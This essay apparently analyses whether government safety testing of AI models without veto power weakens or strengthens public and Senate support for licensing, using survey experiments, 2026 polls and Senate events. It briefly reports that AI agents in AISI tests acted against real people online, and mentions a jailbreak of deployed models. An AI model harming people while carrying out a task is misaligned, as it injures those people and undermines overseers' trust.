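No participant in these experiments learned that a government body had tested a product it could not block. Most of the experiments described changes that would directly reduce the problem, such as less fishing or cleaner electricity, but a test by AISI reduces the danger only if the developer acts on the result. People who understood this would have less reason to stop supporting licensing than participants had to stop supporting a carbon tax.

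But people may not understand it. Many participants in the drug and e-cigarette studies thought official clearance meant more than it did, and Americans with an opinion trusted the government more than Anthropic to judge whether a model was safe. Government testing might therefore reassure people more than a company's own promises do. The carbon tax experiments, which produced some of the larger effects, are the closest parallel because the weak measure there was also a public policy.

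The experiments measured opinion moments after people read about the weak measure. AI testing has gone on for years with little public attention, so any reassurance might build slowly or never reach most people. The tests also don't cover the whole industry. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI, and developers in China can release a model without offering it to either institute first. If Malhotra and colleagues are right about participation, these gaps should limit how much testing crowds out demand for licensing.

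A direct experiment would be cheap. Researchers could tell one random group that government scientists test advanced AI models before release, tell a second group the same thing but add that the scientists cannot block a release, and tell a third group nothing. They would then ask everyone whether they support licensing. By the usual standards of statistical power, they would need about 290 people in each group to detect a fall in support from 80% to 70%, and about 2,900 to detect a fall to 77%, which is closer to the effect Kim and colleagues found.

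### What the public wants

Most Americans still wanted stronger oversight of AI after CAISI and its predecessor had been testing models for about two years. In a June 2026 Verasight survey, 80% of adults supported giving the federal government authority to block an AI system found to pose a risk, and only 6% strongly opposed it. Support was even higher, at 89%, for requiring independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and for requiring companies to disclose their safety test results.

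These figures show that demand for stronger powers continued after testing began, but they do not show whether testing affected it. Without testing, support might have been 85%, or 75%. The June export controls, in force at the time, may also have influenced some answers.

The 80% also probably overstates how firm the support is. Verasight's question about disclosure offered only degrees of support and opposition, with no option for people who were unsure, and the question about blocking seems to have had the same form. When Verasight asked who should generally have the final say in a disagreement over safety, 49% chose the government, 16% the companies, and 35% were not sure. It is also easier to support a power to block systems "found to pose a risk" than to support licensing, under which even a harmless model would have to wait for permission.

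The poll also gives a rough idea of how many people might settle for weaker oversight. Since 89% supported independent review and 80% supported a power to block, at least 9% of adults supported review but not the power to block. Testing without a veto could be close to what they want. The true share may be higher, but most supporters of review also wanted somebody to be able to act on the results.

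A 2026 survey experiment found similar preferences about AI policy in seven countries with different political systems and economies. Participants judged packages of policies whose features varied, which showed how much each feature mattered. People strongly supported regulation and generally preferred safety to innovation and public oversight to self-regulation by companies. They also preferred international rules to national ones. Government testing without a veto falls between public oversight and self-regulation, so we can't tell from the experiment how people would rate it.

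The preference for safety was strongest among people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally. This fits with symbolic reassurance, because a "government-tested" label that made AI seem less risky could also make people care less about regulating it. But it also suggests that a published warning would have the opposite effect. The finding is only a correlation, and people who want strict rules for other reasons may be quicker to see AI as dangerous.

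With support this high, testing probably wouldn't prevent licensing mainly by reassuring the public. Even a fall of 13 percentage points, about as large as the effects of weak voluntary steps on activists, would leave two-thirds of Americans in favour of a power to block releases. Public support doesn't guarantee a law, though, and few voters may care enough about AI to punish a senator who ignores them. Testing is more likely to matter in Congress, where a small number of opponents can stop a bill.

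### The Senate in September 2026

On September 29, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). The same day, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House.

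There are good reasons to think the bill would have failed even without the companies' voluntary accord. It failed within hours of the accord, as it might have if a weak measure had displaced a strong one, but the timing alone cannot show that the accord caused the objection to the bill.

Negotiations over AI legislation had been in trouble for weeks. On September 11, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that senators disagreed about how far a safety law should go. The bill they were discussing was still the most likely route to legislation that year. Five days later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, wrote that the chance to act before the November midterm elections was essentially gone, although a few senators were still trying.

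Democrats generally wanted heavier regulation than Republicans, but members of both parties also disagreed among themselves, according to *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026). These divisions could have kept lawmakers from agreeing on a bill even if companies had signed nothing.

The Senate's bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled before the accord was signed. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), published before dawn in Washington on September 29, the day of the accord, reported that senators might not even be able to introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. The signing itself is very unlikely to have caused this, but senators may have known that the accord was coming, and some may have seen less reason to compromise as a result.

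Cruz's behaviour the next day also suggests a broader explanation, that he objected to more than one kind of AI law. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked a bill by a fellow Republican, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) describes this as part of a long-running dispute between them over how to regulate AI. An accord with AI developers, or CAISI's testing, probably doesn't explain why he would oppose lawsuits over deepfakes.

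Even a senator's stated reasons are limited evidence, because an opponent of regulation who cites a voluntary accord as proof that a law is unnecessary might have found another argument without it. To show that the accord mattered, we would need to find a lawmaker who was ready to support the bill and changed sides because of the accord. A single objection under unanimous consent is also weak evidence about demand for the bill, because the procedure lets one senator block a proposal that the other 99 support.

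The damage to Warner's bill may be temporary. Belmore reports that Warner promised to keep pushing it but expected Congress to stay away from Washington until after the November 3 elections. If the accord does weaken support for a law, the effect should be easier to see once Congress has time to legislate, because supporters will no longer be able to attribute delays to the schedule and opponents will have to explain what they would do instead.

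Experiments offer little support for the idea that voluntary action makes companies more persuasive to the public. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study who read about Coca-Cola's pledges thought better of the company's morals and credibility, but were no more influenced by its stated position on the bottle law. The researchers caution that their experiments reveal little about direct lobbying of regulators. CAISI's tests may be much more useful to a developer's lobbyist in a private meeting than an advertisement is to a company, but nobody has measured this.

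### When testing increases demand for stronger powers

Testing could also make licensing more likely, because testers find things that alarm people. In mid-September 2026, before the talks stalled, alarm about AI was pushing senators towards legislation. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

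AISI may have contributed to the alarm. Six weeks earlier it had reported that AI agents in its tests had acted against real people on the internet. But there was a lot of other worrying news about AI, and the timing is no better evidence here than it was for the White House accord. The episode does show that two years of government testing had not made Congress complacent, and that alarm alone was not enough to produce a law before the election.

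The events of June show a clearer link between finding a flaw and stronger action, though CAISI did not find the flaw. After Amazon reported its jailbreak, the government used export controls to take Fable and Mythos offline. An official who learns of a dangerous weakness but has no proper power to act on it may use whatever power is available, and people can then cite the messy result as a reason to pass a clear law.

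Improvised controls can also become an argument against government control. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that a bipartisan group of lawmakers demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and that Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued. Policy experts warned that they could undermine American leadership in AI. People who disliked the controls could reasonably conclude that Congress should set out when the government may stop a release, or that it should not have this power at all.

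Weak testing can make a stronger law easier to write as well as more popular. A licensing authority would need staff who can evaluate advanced models and a sense of what counts as a bad result. AISI and CAISI are developing both. The draft Great American AI Act, for example, would give CAISI a role in licensing auditors, and it would be hard to give that role to an agency with no testing experience. But a law that builds on a weak institution may still be weak, since developers could still ignore the auditors.

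The effect of testing on demand for licensing depends largely on whether people learn what the testers find. A published report of a serious flaw gives supporters of licensing an example to cite and reminds readers that the developer was free to release the model anyway. AISI publishes such reports about American models, but CAISI now largely does not. If Americans know about the tests but not the failures, testing is more likely to reassure them than to make them demand licensing.
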